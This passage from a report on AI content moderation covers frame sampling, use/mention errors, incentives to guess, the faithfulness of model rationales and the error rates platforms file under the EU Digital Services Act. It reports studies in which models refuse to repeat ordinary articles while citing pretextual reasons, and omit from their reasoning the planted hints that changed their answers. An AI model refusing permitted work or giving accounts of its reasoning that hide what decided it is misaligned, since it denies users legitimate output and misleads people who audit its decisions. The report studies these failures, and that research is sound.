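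Video causes a different loss of information, because a model usually receives only a sample of frames. Processing all of them would be expensive. If the sample contains one frame every five seconds, an event that lasts two seconds has a 60% chance of falling entirely between frames. For example, one frame might show a man lying on the ground after tripping, and the next might show another man, who ran over to help, gripping his arm. If the model describes an assault, it has filled the gap between two accurate frames with an event that never happened.

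TikTok's model has some difficulty with video. It scored 54.8 on VideoMME and 38.2 on LVBench, two public tests of video understanding, while Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model of similar size, scored 62.4 and 46.5. These scores reflect many abilities, so they do not isolate the effect of sampling frames. Ye and colleagues treat interpreting events over time as a separate target for development.

### Missing context

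Even a perfect conversion covers only the item the platform submits, and the conversation or relationship that explains it may be missing. Meaning also depends on local usage. When a British man says he is going out for a "fag", he means a cigarette, but an American reader may see a slur.

When the verdict depends on a fact the content does not show, the model has to make an assumption. The fish video, for example, may not show that the man behind the camera is the speaker's brother. The model could write in its rationale that their relationship is unclear. If it calls him "the victim" instead, it presents an assumption about the user's conduct as fact.

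Models can confuse making a statement with quoting or condemning it, an error researchers have measured in some detail. Philosophers distinguish the two as use and mention. Someone who writes that vaccines alter DNA uses the claim, while someone who writes "The claim that vaccines alter DNA is false" mentions it. A moderation model that relies on alarming words will treat these posts alike because they share most of those words.

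Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this with hateful or misleading posts paired with replies that opposed them. The models classified each text by itself, so replies such as "What do you mean by being forced fed?" were hard to interpret without the posts they answered. When asked whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation.

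They also asked the question a platform would ask, whether the text is hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% and 10.2% of the replies, respectively, so it often confused use with mention and still reached the right verdict. But the two errors were related. Across both subjects, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognised as mention.

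According to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025), Gligorić said at a conference in September 2025 that LLMs, including the most up-to-date commercial ones, fail to tell opposing speech from the speech it opposes in at least 15–20% of cases. Bernard does not name the newer models or give separate results for recognising use and mention and for flagging violations. The published results suggest that the figure refers to recognising use and mention, in which case it overstates how often models would flag the replies as violations. The figure still suggests that the problem persisted in newer models in late 2025.

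Some of the errors were linked to particular words. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people and 1.2% of those defending women. It flagged replies to misinformation more often when they contained terms such as "mRNA", and less often when they contained strong rejections such as "lies" or "fake". It also flagged 25.0% of replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, compared with 9.8% of those that did not. The gap was wider for replies to hate speech, at 28.6% compared with 7.2%, but the 28.6% could represent just two errors in seven replies.

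A better prompt removed much of the error. It included definitions of use and mention, an explanation that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. Wrongly flagged replies fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The share of real violations that GPT-4 caught fell only slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate speech and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation. Examples alone reduced wrongly flagged replies to 5.0% for hate speech and 5.3% for misinformation, so step-by-step reasoning does not explain all of the improvement.

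The study scored verdicts but did not check whether the reasoning text was accurate. But a wrong verdict of this kind leads naturally to an unsupported claim. If a user disputes the claim that vaccines alter DNA, and a model mistakes the reply for misinformation and has to give a reason, the obvious one is that the user claims vaccines alter DNA.

### The incentive to guess

Models often give a verdict when they lack the information for one, even though they could report that they cannot tell. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to initial training, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from this stage will get at least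 about 20% of birthdays wrong. A moderation model is in an even worse position with a private user's past or intentions, which may appear nowhere in its training data.

Models also make errors about text in their input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, although the word contains only one. They suggest that the model miscounts partly because it receives the word in chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that first writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted correctly. A false quotation from a user's post is the same kind of error, since the correct wording was in the input.

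Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining, however weak the evidence. If a model is 55% confident that a post contains a threat, answering "violation" scores 0.55 points on average, and "cannot tell" scores none. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

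Their proposed remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to set the penalty for errors accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t set at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. The model that is 55% confident would now expect 0.55 − 0.45 × 9 = −3.5 points from "violation", and would do better to abstain.

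Kalai and colleagues tested no moderation systems, so applying their account to moderation requires some inference. They counted the tests that score only correct answers, and arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score on such tests. It is less certain that developers' efforts to do well on these tests produce a habit of guessing, or that the habit carries over to judging posts. A platform that selects a moderation model only by its share of correct verdicts would create the same incentive to guess.

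### How the prompt can invite a detail

Moderation prompts often don't let the model abstain. Gligorić and colleagues limited the models to answering A or B in their main tests, and TikTok's ranker can answer only Yes or No. The model may invent details when the platform also asks for an explanation, because it must then justify one of two answers even if the post supports neither.

The order of the verdict and the rationale probably matters as well. A model generates each token based on the ones before it. If it gives a verdict of "violation" first, the rationale is likely to describe a violation, because text that follows that word in the training data mostly does. If the rationale comes first and mentions a knife that the content does not show, the model bases its verdict partly on that knife. Neither order prevents the error, and testing is needed to determine which does less harm in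 moderation.

The model may take details from the wording of the rule instead of the post. A rule against "threats to kill or injure a child" puts those words in the prompt before the model has processed the post, which makes them more likely to appear in the response. This follows from how the models work, but this report does not establish how large the effect is in moderation. It would be greatest for ambiguous posts, since a clear post has more influence on the response. *New sources of inaccuracy?* adds that vague or conflicting prompts make invented content more likely, which is a concern for long platform rules with many exceptions.

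Requiring a model to give a specific reason adds to the pressure to invent details. Kalai and colleagues observe that models tend to bluff with precise answers, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be safer. A moderation model might similarly write "he threatens a man with a knife" when the post supports only "he may be threatening someone". If a platform's staff rate the precise version as the better explanation, and the platform trains the model on their ratings, the training will reward the model for inventing the man and the knife.

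### What training leaves out

Ye and colleagues, engineers at TikTok, describe in unusual detail how training can damage a moderation model, and group the failures they met into five types. Several of these would leave a model with poorer evidence about a post and make it more likely to rely on what posts usually contain, though none is a measurement of fabricated claims.

One type begins before training, when software filters the data. Filters remove recordings with poor sound, and those whose sound, picture and text do not match well. Ye and colleagues describe the result with a formula:

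q(x) = p(x) × S(x) / average of S

The share of a kind of content in the training data, q(x), is its share of the platform's traffic, p(x), times the probability that the filters keep it, S(x), divided by the average of S over all traffic. Suppose noisy arguments in a minority language make up 2% of traffic, and the filters keep 10% of them but 80% of everything else. Their share of the training data falls to about 0.25%. Engineers can give the surviving examples more weight, but they can't restore a kind of content this way if the filters removed every example of it.

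The paper does not report how much its filters removed. TikTok's model had a high Arabic error rate on the FLEURS speech test, which may be a result of the filtering. Google's Gemma-4-E2B had an Arabic error rate of 22.05%, less than half that of TikTok's model, so the difficulty of the language cannot fully explain the gap. Ye and colleagues recommend checking how much Arabic remained after filtering.

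Filtering may also preserve the recogniser errors described above. TikTok's model began its audio training on about a million hours of recordings transcribed by other speech recognisers. The engineers removed repetitive transcripts. This would catch loops, but a fluent invented sentence could pass. Zolkepli makes a related argument about models trained on Whisper's output. If developers delete every transcript in which Whisper wrote words over silence, the new model never learns to write nothing when the audio is silent. It is unknown whether either problem affects TikTok's model.

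Past moderation decisions can also mislead a model. Bernard describes a talk by an engineer at Sony PlayStation, where classifiers rated positive remarks about protected groups as probably discriminatory. The moderated messages used for training had mentioned those groups mostly in abuse. The classifiers may have been an older kind that writes no rationale, but a generative model trained on similar records could learn the same association and then describe an attack that the message does not contain.

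### What training rewards

Two more of TikTok's failure types concern the stage at which the model learns to connect sound with language. If engineers end this stage too early, the connection is unreliable and the fault carries over into later training. If they reward only accurate transcription, the model may learn to capture the words without the tone, the background noise or the speaker's intent. To address the second problem, TikTok devoted 20% of the audio training to an exercise in which the model hears the beginning of a recording and writes how the speech continues.

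The next stage, instruction tuning, trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions. It greatly improved the model's reasoning about sound but made its speech recognition worse. The table shows the average error rate on FLEURS (lower is better) and scores on MMAU and MMSU, two audio question-answering tests (higher is better).

| Training so far | FLEURS error | MMAU | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
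| Audio training | 29.26% | 34.2 | 18.98 |
| Audio training, then instruction tuning | 34.90% | 71.0 | 51.06 |
| Audio training with the continuation exercise | 17.98% | 52.5 | 40.98 |
| The same, then instruction tuning | 33.87% | 72.4 | 51.34 |

The continuation exercise cut the speech error sharply, but instruction tuning then nearly doubled it, so it ended only about one point lower than without the exercise. The loss is avoidable, since the model in the paper's final comparison had an average error of 13.45%.

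Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to instruction tuning, which rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it. The model can often answer from the picture, the caption or what is usual in such videos, without making full use of the speech. This shortcut works well on typical posts. But on an unusual one, such as a family joke spoken over footage of a knife, the model could describe what such videos normally show.

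In the last of the five failure types, better transcription did not make the model better at moderation. The engineers compared two training mixtures, one weighted towards speech recognition and the other towards reasoning and other sounds, with the same total amount of training. The first had a FLEURS error of 20.29% and scored 0.459 for sexual content and 0.517 for violence, on the same ranking measure as before. The second had an error of 29.90% but scored 0.565 and 0.580. A platform that chose the second for its moderation scores could expect more mistakes if it also asked the model to quote users.

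## Whether the stated reason is the one that produced the verdict

A model that has learned a shortcut in training can give a different reason for its verdict. It might flag a video because a knife is visible but quote a harsh word from the audio as its reason. Even if the quotation is accurate, the rationale would misreport how the model reached its verdict.

A rationale is faithful if it reports what produced the verdict. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) similarly defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes the model's decision-making process. Faithfulness comes in degrees, because a rationale may name some causes of the verdict and omit others.

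### Faithful, grounded and persuasive

Suppose parents of the rival team report the coach's post, and the platform adds a line to the model's prompt: "14 users reported this post for violence." The model returns "violation" with the rationale "The caption contains the words 'We're going to kill them on Saturday'. The video shows children. The rule forbids threats of death." Every statement in the rationale is true, but when an engineer deletes the line about the reports and runs the model again, it returns "no violation". The rationale is grounded but not faithful, because it omits the user reports that changed the verdict.

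A rationale can also be false but faithful. If a model mistakes a boy's corner flag for a rifle and marks the video as a violation for that reason, the rationale "a boy is holding a rifle" is wrong about the video but gives the model's actual reason. An engineer can see from it that the model misidentified the flag.

A rationale can also be persuasive without being the reason for the verdict. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of explainable hate-speech detection, distinguishes plausibility, how believable an explanation is, from faithfulness, whether it reflects what produced the verdict. Readers judge plausibility from the post and the explanation, which don't show them how the model reached its verdict. Fluency is a poor guide even to whether the explanation is correct. In *Explain the Flag*, annotators gave explanations of wrong verdicts lower marks for content, but the writing was often still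 acceptably fluent.

### Removing the cited words

The process that leads a model to its verdict is usually unknown, so researchers change the input and see whether the verdict changes. One method is to remove the words that the rationale cites. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, built this into a set of measures for hate-speech explanations. Their program finds the words that the rationale quotes, masks them in the post, and compares the model's probability of hate before and after:

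quotation faithfulness = |p(original) − p(masked)|

For the coach's post, the score would be 0.70 if masking "kill them" lowered the probability of a violation from 0.90 to 0.20. If the probability fell only to 0.88, the score would be 0.02, meaning the quoted words had almost no effect. For a "not hateful" verdict, the score is 1 minus the change, because a harmless post should contain no decisive words. A rationale that quotes nothing or the whole post scores zero.

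Hu and Lee tested seven models, all now old, on six datasets. On one, HateCheck, GPT-4o was right 92.2% of the time and averaged 0.813 for quotation faithfulness. Mistral-7B was right 85.3% of the time but averaged only 0.156. Some of Mistral's rationales may have scored zero because they quoted nothing or everything, but either way, its accuracy did not indicate the problem.

*X-MuTeST* also uses a complementary test, which keeps only the cited words and checks whether they support the same verdict alone.

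These tests can mislead in several ways. Masking leaves an odd sentence, such as "We're going to ____ on Saturday", and the verdict may change partly because the model has rarely processed anything like it. If the caption also said "destroy them", either phrase might be enough for a violation, so masking one would change nothing even though both mattered. Masking also tests only what the rationale cites. If the model needed both the word "kill" and the 14 reports to find a violation, masking "kill them" would overturn the verdict, and the coach's rationale would pass even though it omits the reports.

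Hu and Lee found that their measure agreed with three annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But the annotators saw only the post, the prediction and the explanation, so they could judge whether a quotation looked decisive, not whether it had produced the verdict.

### Planting a cue

To catch omissions, researchers add a cue to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) searched for inserted words that change a model's prediction. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used a simpler version that inserts an adjective before a random noun or an adverb before a random verb. Suppose "Proud of these kids" becomes "Proud of these ruthless kids" and the verdict changes to "violation". If the new explanation doesn't mention "ruthless", it is counted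 as unfaithful.

Much of the later work on models' step-by-step reasoning builds on Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Turpin and colleagues' test of social bias, models often gave stereotyped answers and explained them without mentioning the feature that had triggered the stereotype. A moderation model could likewise flag a post because of its author's dialect and cite only the wording.

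In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. According to Young, the researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length and detail are not evidence of faithfulness.

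Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

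| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

A note that 14 users reported a post is more like the professor's opinion than like the stolen answer, so a moderation model might often leave it out when explaining its verdict. This is a guess, since the tests used quiz questions rather than posts.

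A cruder keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A platform that shows users or reviewers only the final text could therefore leave out the more informative part. But the gap may be smaller for moderation rationales, because the quiz prompt asked the models to select one answer and gave them little reason to explain it in the final text.

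The percentages depend heavily on the method. When Young checked with keyword rules and a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh under one method and first under the other, although Young says the ranking of the models stays stable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. A platform can't use any of these rates in place of its own, but every model in both studies failed to mention some of the hints that had changed its answers.

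Planting a cue tests only whether the model's rationale mentions that cue. The rationale could mention the 14 reports and still omit the author's dialect, even if the dialect also affected the verdict. The answer may also have changed for a reason other than the cue, in which case the cue did not belong in the rationale.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning. Young describes a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the altered part. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so a platform that asks for the rationale before the verdict would have to test its own prompts.

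### Models that judge and then rationalise

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied a task closer to moderation, in which a model judges texts and explains its choice. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, both summaries in a pair came from the same LLM and had the same meaning, but labels credited one to an LLM and the other to older software. Any effect of the labels on the verdict was therefore unrelated to quality.

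Without labels, the models chose the first summary in 460 to 550 of the 1,000 pairs. When it was labelled as LLM-written, they chose it in 750 to 1,000. They still chose it in 750 to 1,000 pairs when the researchers swapped the labels, so they were not simply favouring the label "LLM". The paper describes this result as resistance to misleading labels in one place and susceptibility to them in another. Either way, adding labels changed verdicts on unchanged texts. In another condition, the models judged the pairs with swapped labels and then saw the original labels, after which 76% to 85% of the verdicts changed.

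Irrelevant features also influenced the explanations. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, between 30% and 55% of explanations used language that matched the padding, for instance by presenting extra length as useful detail. Telling the models to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised the share to between 48% and 70%, because it gave them more places to justify a preference for length.

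A stricter procedure worked better. The model first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, and then had to score the summaries from those notes without adding evidence. Only 15% to 26% of explanations now matched the padding, and 5% to 22% of verdicts changed after the original labels appeared. Much of this stability came from ties, which the models declared in 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. Ties were usually correct, since one human annotator judged 94 of 100 sampled pairs equal and another judged 92 equal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the procedure would perform on a post that clearly breaks a rule.

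Tapwal and colleagues reported no confidence intervals and studied only summaries. They also say that stability under irrelevant cues is necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. A model could ignore every label and still misreport what decided its verdict.

### Applying the reason to similar cases

Outsiders can rarely edit a company's prompts, but they can check whether its model applies its stated reason consistently. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and cited length in 69.8% of its refusals. For example, it refused to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, calling it "very long, detailed, and sensitive", but it repeated more than 380 longer articles.

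When the researchers shortened the refused articles to 19,000 characters, the GPT models still refused some as too long. GPT-5's stated reason for refusing the article "Tech bro" was that it contained recent claims the model could not verify, but GPT-5 repeated many other articles about events after its training data ended.

Length alone cannot explain GPT-4.1's refusals, although length combined with a sensitive subject might. Chance also plays a part, since GPT-4.1 refused 75 of the 100 times that Dai and colleagues submitted the article on anti-abortion movements. A single pair of inconsistent decisions is therefore weak evidence, and a fair comparison needs many similar cases and repeated runs. The study concerns refusals to repeat text, but the method would suit moderation. If a platform removes the coach's post for the words "kill them", an outsider can look for other sporting boasts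 with those words and see how many remain online.

### Can a rationale be the record of a punishment?

These findings support an argument against using a generated rationale as the record of why a platform punished a user:

1. Such a record must state what led to the punishment.
2. A model writes its rationale by choosing probable words, and nothing in that process ensures that the rationale names what led to the verdict.
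3. In experiments, models often omit a cue that changed their answer, and a reader cannot detect the omission from the text.
4. The platform therefore cannot tell from the rationale alone whether it states what led to the verdict, so the rationale cannot serve as the record.

The evidence for the third premise comes from quizzes and summaries, and omissions could be less common in moderation. But the conclusion also has support that does not depend on how common they are. A separate program sets the penalty, so even a perfectly faithful rationale would not explain why the coach received a ban instead of a warning.

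Defenders of rationales can reject the first premise. They would say the coach's concern is whether his post broke the rule. A human moderator may open a case in a bad mood and still decide it properly if the reasons hold up. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework that suits this reply, since it treats an explanation as an argument and evaluates how well the reasons support the verdict. On this view, a platform should confirm the rationale's factual claims and then check that they amount to a violation. If they do, the penalty is justified whatever caused the flag.

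Both checks are necessary, since the coach's rationale passes the first but fails the second. Leaving the second check to the model that wrote the rationale would be risky. Mothilal and colleagues asked four models with up to 70 billion parameters for verdicts and reasons, then questioned them about those reasons. After a "toxic" verdict, they asked whether each reason would be enough alone. After a "not toxic" verdict, they removed one reason and asked whether the rest needed support. The models generally did poorly at giving answers consistent with their own reasons. The standard is debatable, since a reason such as "the insult is aimed at a child" can strengthen a case without being enough alone. Still, a platform could not assume that these models' later answers would be consistent with the reasons in their notices.

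Checking each rationale also does not detect selective enforcement. Suppose a hundred users post real threats, and the model flags only the ten whose posts carry a note about user reports. All ten rationales could pass every check, because all ten posts break the rule. The checks would not reveal that the reports determined who faced a penalty, because nobody examines the ninety posts the model cleared.

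The argument against rationales establishes only that the platform may not know why the model flagged the coach. The penalty could still be correct, and the argument offers him no useful substitute for the rationale. A log of the prompt, the score and the threshold would describe the decision more accurately, but it would not identify which words broke which rule.

A platform can give the user a checked justification and separately log the exact prompt, the model version, the score, the threshold and any earlier violations the program counted. An auditor could use that log to rerun the coach's case several times without the line about the 14 reports and see whether the verdict changed.

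## How often a flag is wrong

Rerunning the coach's case can show why the model flagged one post, but a platform needs error rates to know how many other blameless users the model flags. These rates are easy to misread. If a model wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts, most of its flags can still be wrong, because nearly all posts are harmless.

### When violations are rare

Precision depends on the prevalence of violations (π), the system's recall (r) and its false-positive rate (f), which is the share of permitted posts that it flags. Among N posts, πN break the rule, and the system flags r × πN of them. It also flags f × (1 − π)N of the permitted posts. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives

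precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a platform uses a model with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate to check one million posts, of which 0.1% break a rule. The model flags 950 of the 1,000 violating posts and 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted ones. This means 91% of its 10,940 flags are wrong (a precision of 8.7%), even though it classifies 99% of all posts correctly.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves 999 false flags and raises precision to 48.7%, so a flag is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. To reach 90% precision, the model would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless post in 9,500. Better recall barely helps, since catching all 1,000 violations at the original false-positive rate would raise precision only to 9.1%.

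The table gives the precision of a model with 95% recall.

| Prevalence | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 48.7% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| 30% | 97.6% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

A prevalence of 0.1% is realistic for a single rule. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. Platforms usually calculate prevalence from the content people view, which excludes violations removed before anyone saw them, so the share among uploads may be higher.

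### What filtering changes

A filter placed before the model raises the prevalence of violations among the posts the model judges. Suppose a filter discards 97.5% of the million posts, as TikTok's router does, and the remaining 25,000 include 900 of the 1,000 violations, a prevalence of 3.6%. If the model keeps its 95% recall and 1% false-positive rate, it flags 855 violating posts and 241 harmless ones, so its precision is 78%.

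That is probably too optimistic. The harmless posts that pass a filter resemble violations, such as the video of the woman cutting up a fish, so the model is more likely to misjudge them. In the worst case, the filter passes all 9,990 harmless posts that the model would wrongly flag. Precision would then be 855/10,845, or 7.9%, slightly worse than with no filter, because the filter also misses 100 violations.

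The benefit therefore depends on whether the two stages make different mistakes. A platform should measure the model's false-positive rate on the posts the filter sends to it, since a rate measured on ordinary uploads would probably underestimate it. User reports can raise prevalence in the same way, unless people report posts they merely dislike.

### From posts to accounts

People post many times, and each post is another chance of an error. If each of a user's n harmless posts has a probability f of drawing a false flag, and every flag leads to a strike (a recorded violation that counts towards a ban), then

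P(at least one wrongful strike) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a moderation system wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts, a user with 100 harmless posts has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong flag, and a user with 1,000 has a 63% chance. If the platform banned people after three strikes, the user with 1,000 harmless posts would have about an 8% chance of a ban, assuming that strikes never expired and no appeal succeeded.

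The formula assumes that every post has the same chance of a false flag and that an error on one post does not make an error on the next more likely. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A fishmonger who films herself at work shows a knife in every video, and a model that wrongly flags one video will probably flag others.

The next table compares two situations in which 100,000 users each publish 100 harmless posts and the average false-positive rate is 0.1%. In the second, the model wrongly flags 10% of the posts by 1,000 of these users and none of the posts by the rest.

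| Errors | Users with at least one wrongful strike | Users with three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, same rate for everyone | about 9,500 | about 15 |
| Concentrated on 1,000 users | about 1,000 | about 998 |

Errors concentrated on a few users harm each of them far more than errors spread across many. A three-strike rule protects users well against random errors, but hardly at all against a model that repeatedly misunderstands the same kind of video.

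### What a benchmark can establish

Test sets for moderation models usually contain a much higher share of violations than a platform's traffic does. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests two models, Jev and Laya, that take written rules or earlier decisions as input and return a choice or a probability instead of prose. In one of its five datasets, drawn from the social network Bluesky, 30% of the posts (1,105 of 3,689) were unsafe. Another dataset pairs each rule-breaking Reddit comment with a compliant one, so half its comments are violations. The model in the example above would have a precision of 97.6% on a set with 30% violations, compared with 8.7% on the million posts.

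The false-positive rate carries over better from a test to a platform, provided that the harmless posts in the two are similar. For the Reddit comments, Mazzoni and Failla measure No-Violation Recall, the share of compliant comments that a model correctly clears. The false-positive rate is 1 minus this share. If 0.1% of comments broke the rules, a model that caught 95% of violations and had a No-Violation Recall of 95% would be right in fewer than 2% of its flags.

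A model can lower its false-positive rate without getting better at telling violations from permitted posts, simply by flagging fewer posts of every kind, as it would with a higher threshold. When Mazzoni and Failla gave Laya earlier decisions on similar posts, this often changed how many posts it flagged or cleared without making it better at telling the two apart. Jev generally did improve at this when given earlier decisions.

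The benchmark's 2,584 safe Bluesky posts are also too few to show that a model is accurate enough to remove posts without further checks. Even if a model wrongly flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.12% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At 0.1% prevalence and 95% recall, that rate would make more than half of its flags wrong.

Ye and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve for their tests at TikTok because the numbers of violating and permitted posts were unequal. This measure reflects false flags better than accuracy, but it also changes with the share of posts that are violations. Their score of 0.580 for violence therefore applies to the mix of videos in their test set.

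### TikTok's 97.6%

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026 and covered July to December 2025.

TikTok's report counted about 112 million removals, 93.8% of them without human review. Social Media Today (2026) quotes the company as saying "97.6% of automated enforcement decisions" were "confirmed as correct". If that rate applies to the roughly 105 million automated removals, about 2.5 million of them were wrong.

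The 2.4% error rate is a share of automated decisions, so it excludes removals by people and violations that nobody found. It is less clear what counts as a decision. *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, from Mobile Marketing Reads, says that TikTok's removals include videos, livestreams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. But *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) says that TikTok's DSA report lists 258.69 million actions that the company took on its own initiative under its terms. The Commission's public database, to which platforms must submit a record of each decision, contains 169.18 million such actions for the same period. A 2.4% error rate would mean a different number of mistakes for each of these totals.

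TikTok also does not say who confirmed the decisions. In its September 2023 report, it called the outcomes of user appeals "the relevant measure" of its automated moderation (TikTok, 2023). If TikTok still calculates accuracy that way, "confirmed as correct" includes every wrongful removal that a user never appealed. If staff instead checked a random sample, the 97.6% figure would be much more meaningful.

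The change over time is hard to interpret for the same reasons. TikTok reported an accuracy rate of 99.1% for the second half of 2024, according to Social Media Today, so the share of wrong decisions appears to have risen from 0.9% to 2.4% in a year. However, TikTok was by then counting much more content, including comments, which may be harder to judge than videos. Before it included comments, TikTok (2025) reported only about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it reported about 104 million, 94.1% of them automated, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026).

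### Other figures filed in the EU

Trujillo and colleagues collected the accuracy, precision and recall that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Accuracy here means the share of all verdicts that were correct. If all three figures describe the same set of items, they also reveal what share of that set broke the rules:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision)/precision)

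The numerator is the share of items the system misjudged. The denominator is the number of mistakes, both misses and false flags, per violating item. The last column of the table gives the result for the filed figures, allowing for rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
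| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | 63–86% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | impossible |

The platforms evidently tested very different mixtures of content. TikTok's figures fit a test set with only about 37 harmless items for every 1,000 violating ones. The system would have flagged 938 of the violating items and missed 62, and it would have wrongly flagged 23 of the harmless items and correctly cleared about 14. A set with so few harmless items cannot represent TikTok's uploads. TikTok's recall of 0.938 also equals the 93.8% of violating content that it says it handled without human review. If TikTok reused that percentage, its "recall" is the share of detected violations that automation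 handled alone, and it leaves out violations that nobody detected.

Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from the same set of items. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy must be at least about 0.89, but Snapchat reported 0.84. It may have averaged the figures across countries or used a different sample for each. Its parent company issued a second version of the report on 1 April 2026 (Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026)), so the figures may have changed.

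Accuracy is a poor measure of a moderation system when violations are rare. By YouTube's own figures, its system missed 99.85% of violations in user content but classified 98.9% of items correctly. A system that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy. Facebook reported perfect accuracy but a recall of 52%.

The DSA also requires these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube filed them by country instead, and Pinterest filed neither breakdown, so a model that works badly in a minority language could go unnoticed on these platforms. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* called the accuracy information that platforms had supplied under the Act "essentially meaningless". The figures are still not comparable, although the common format has made them easier to collect.

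### Meta's figures

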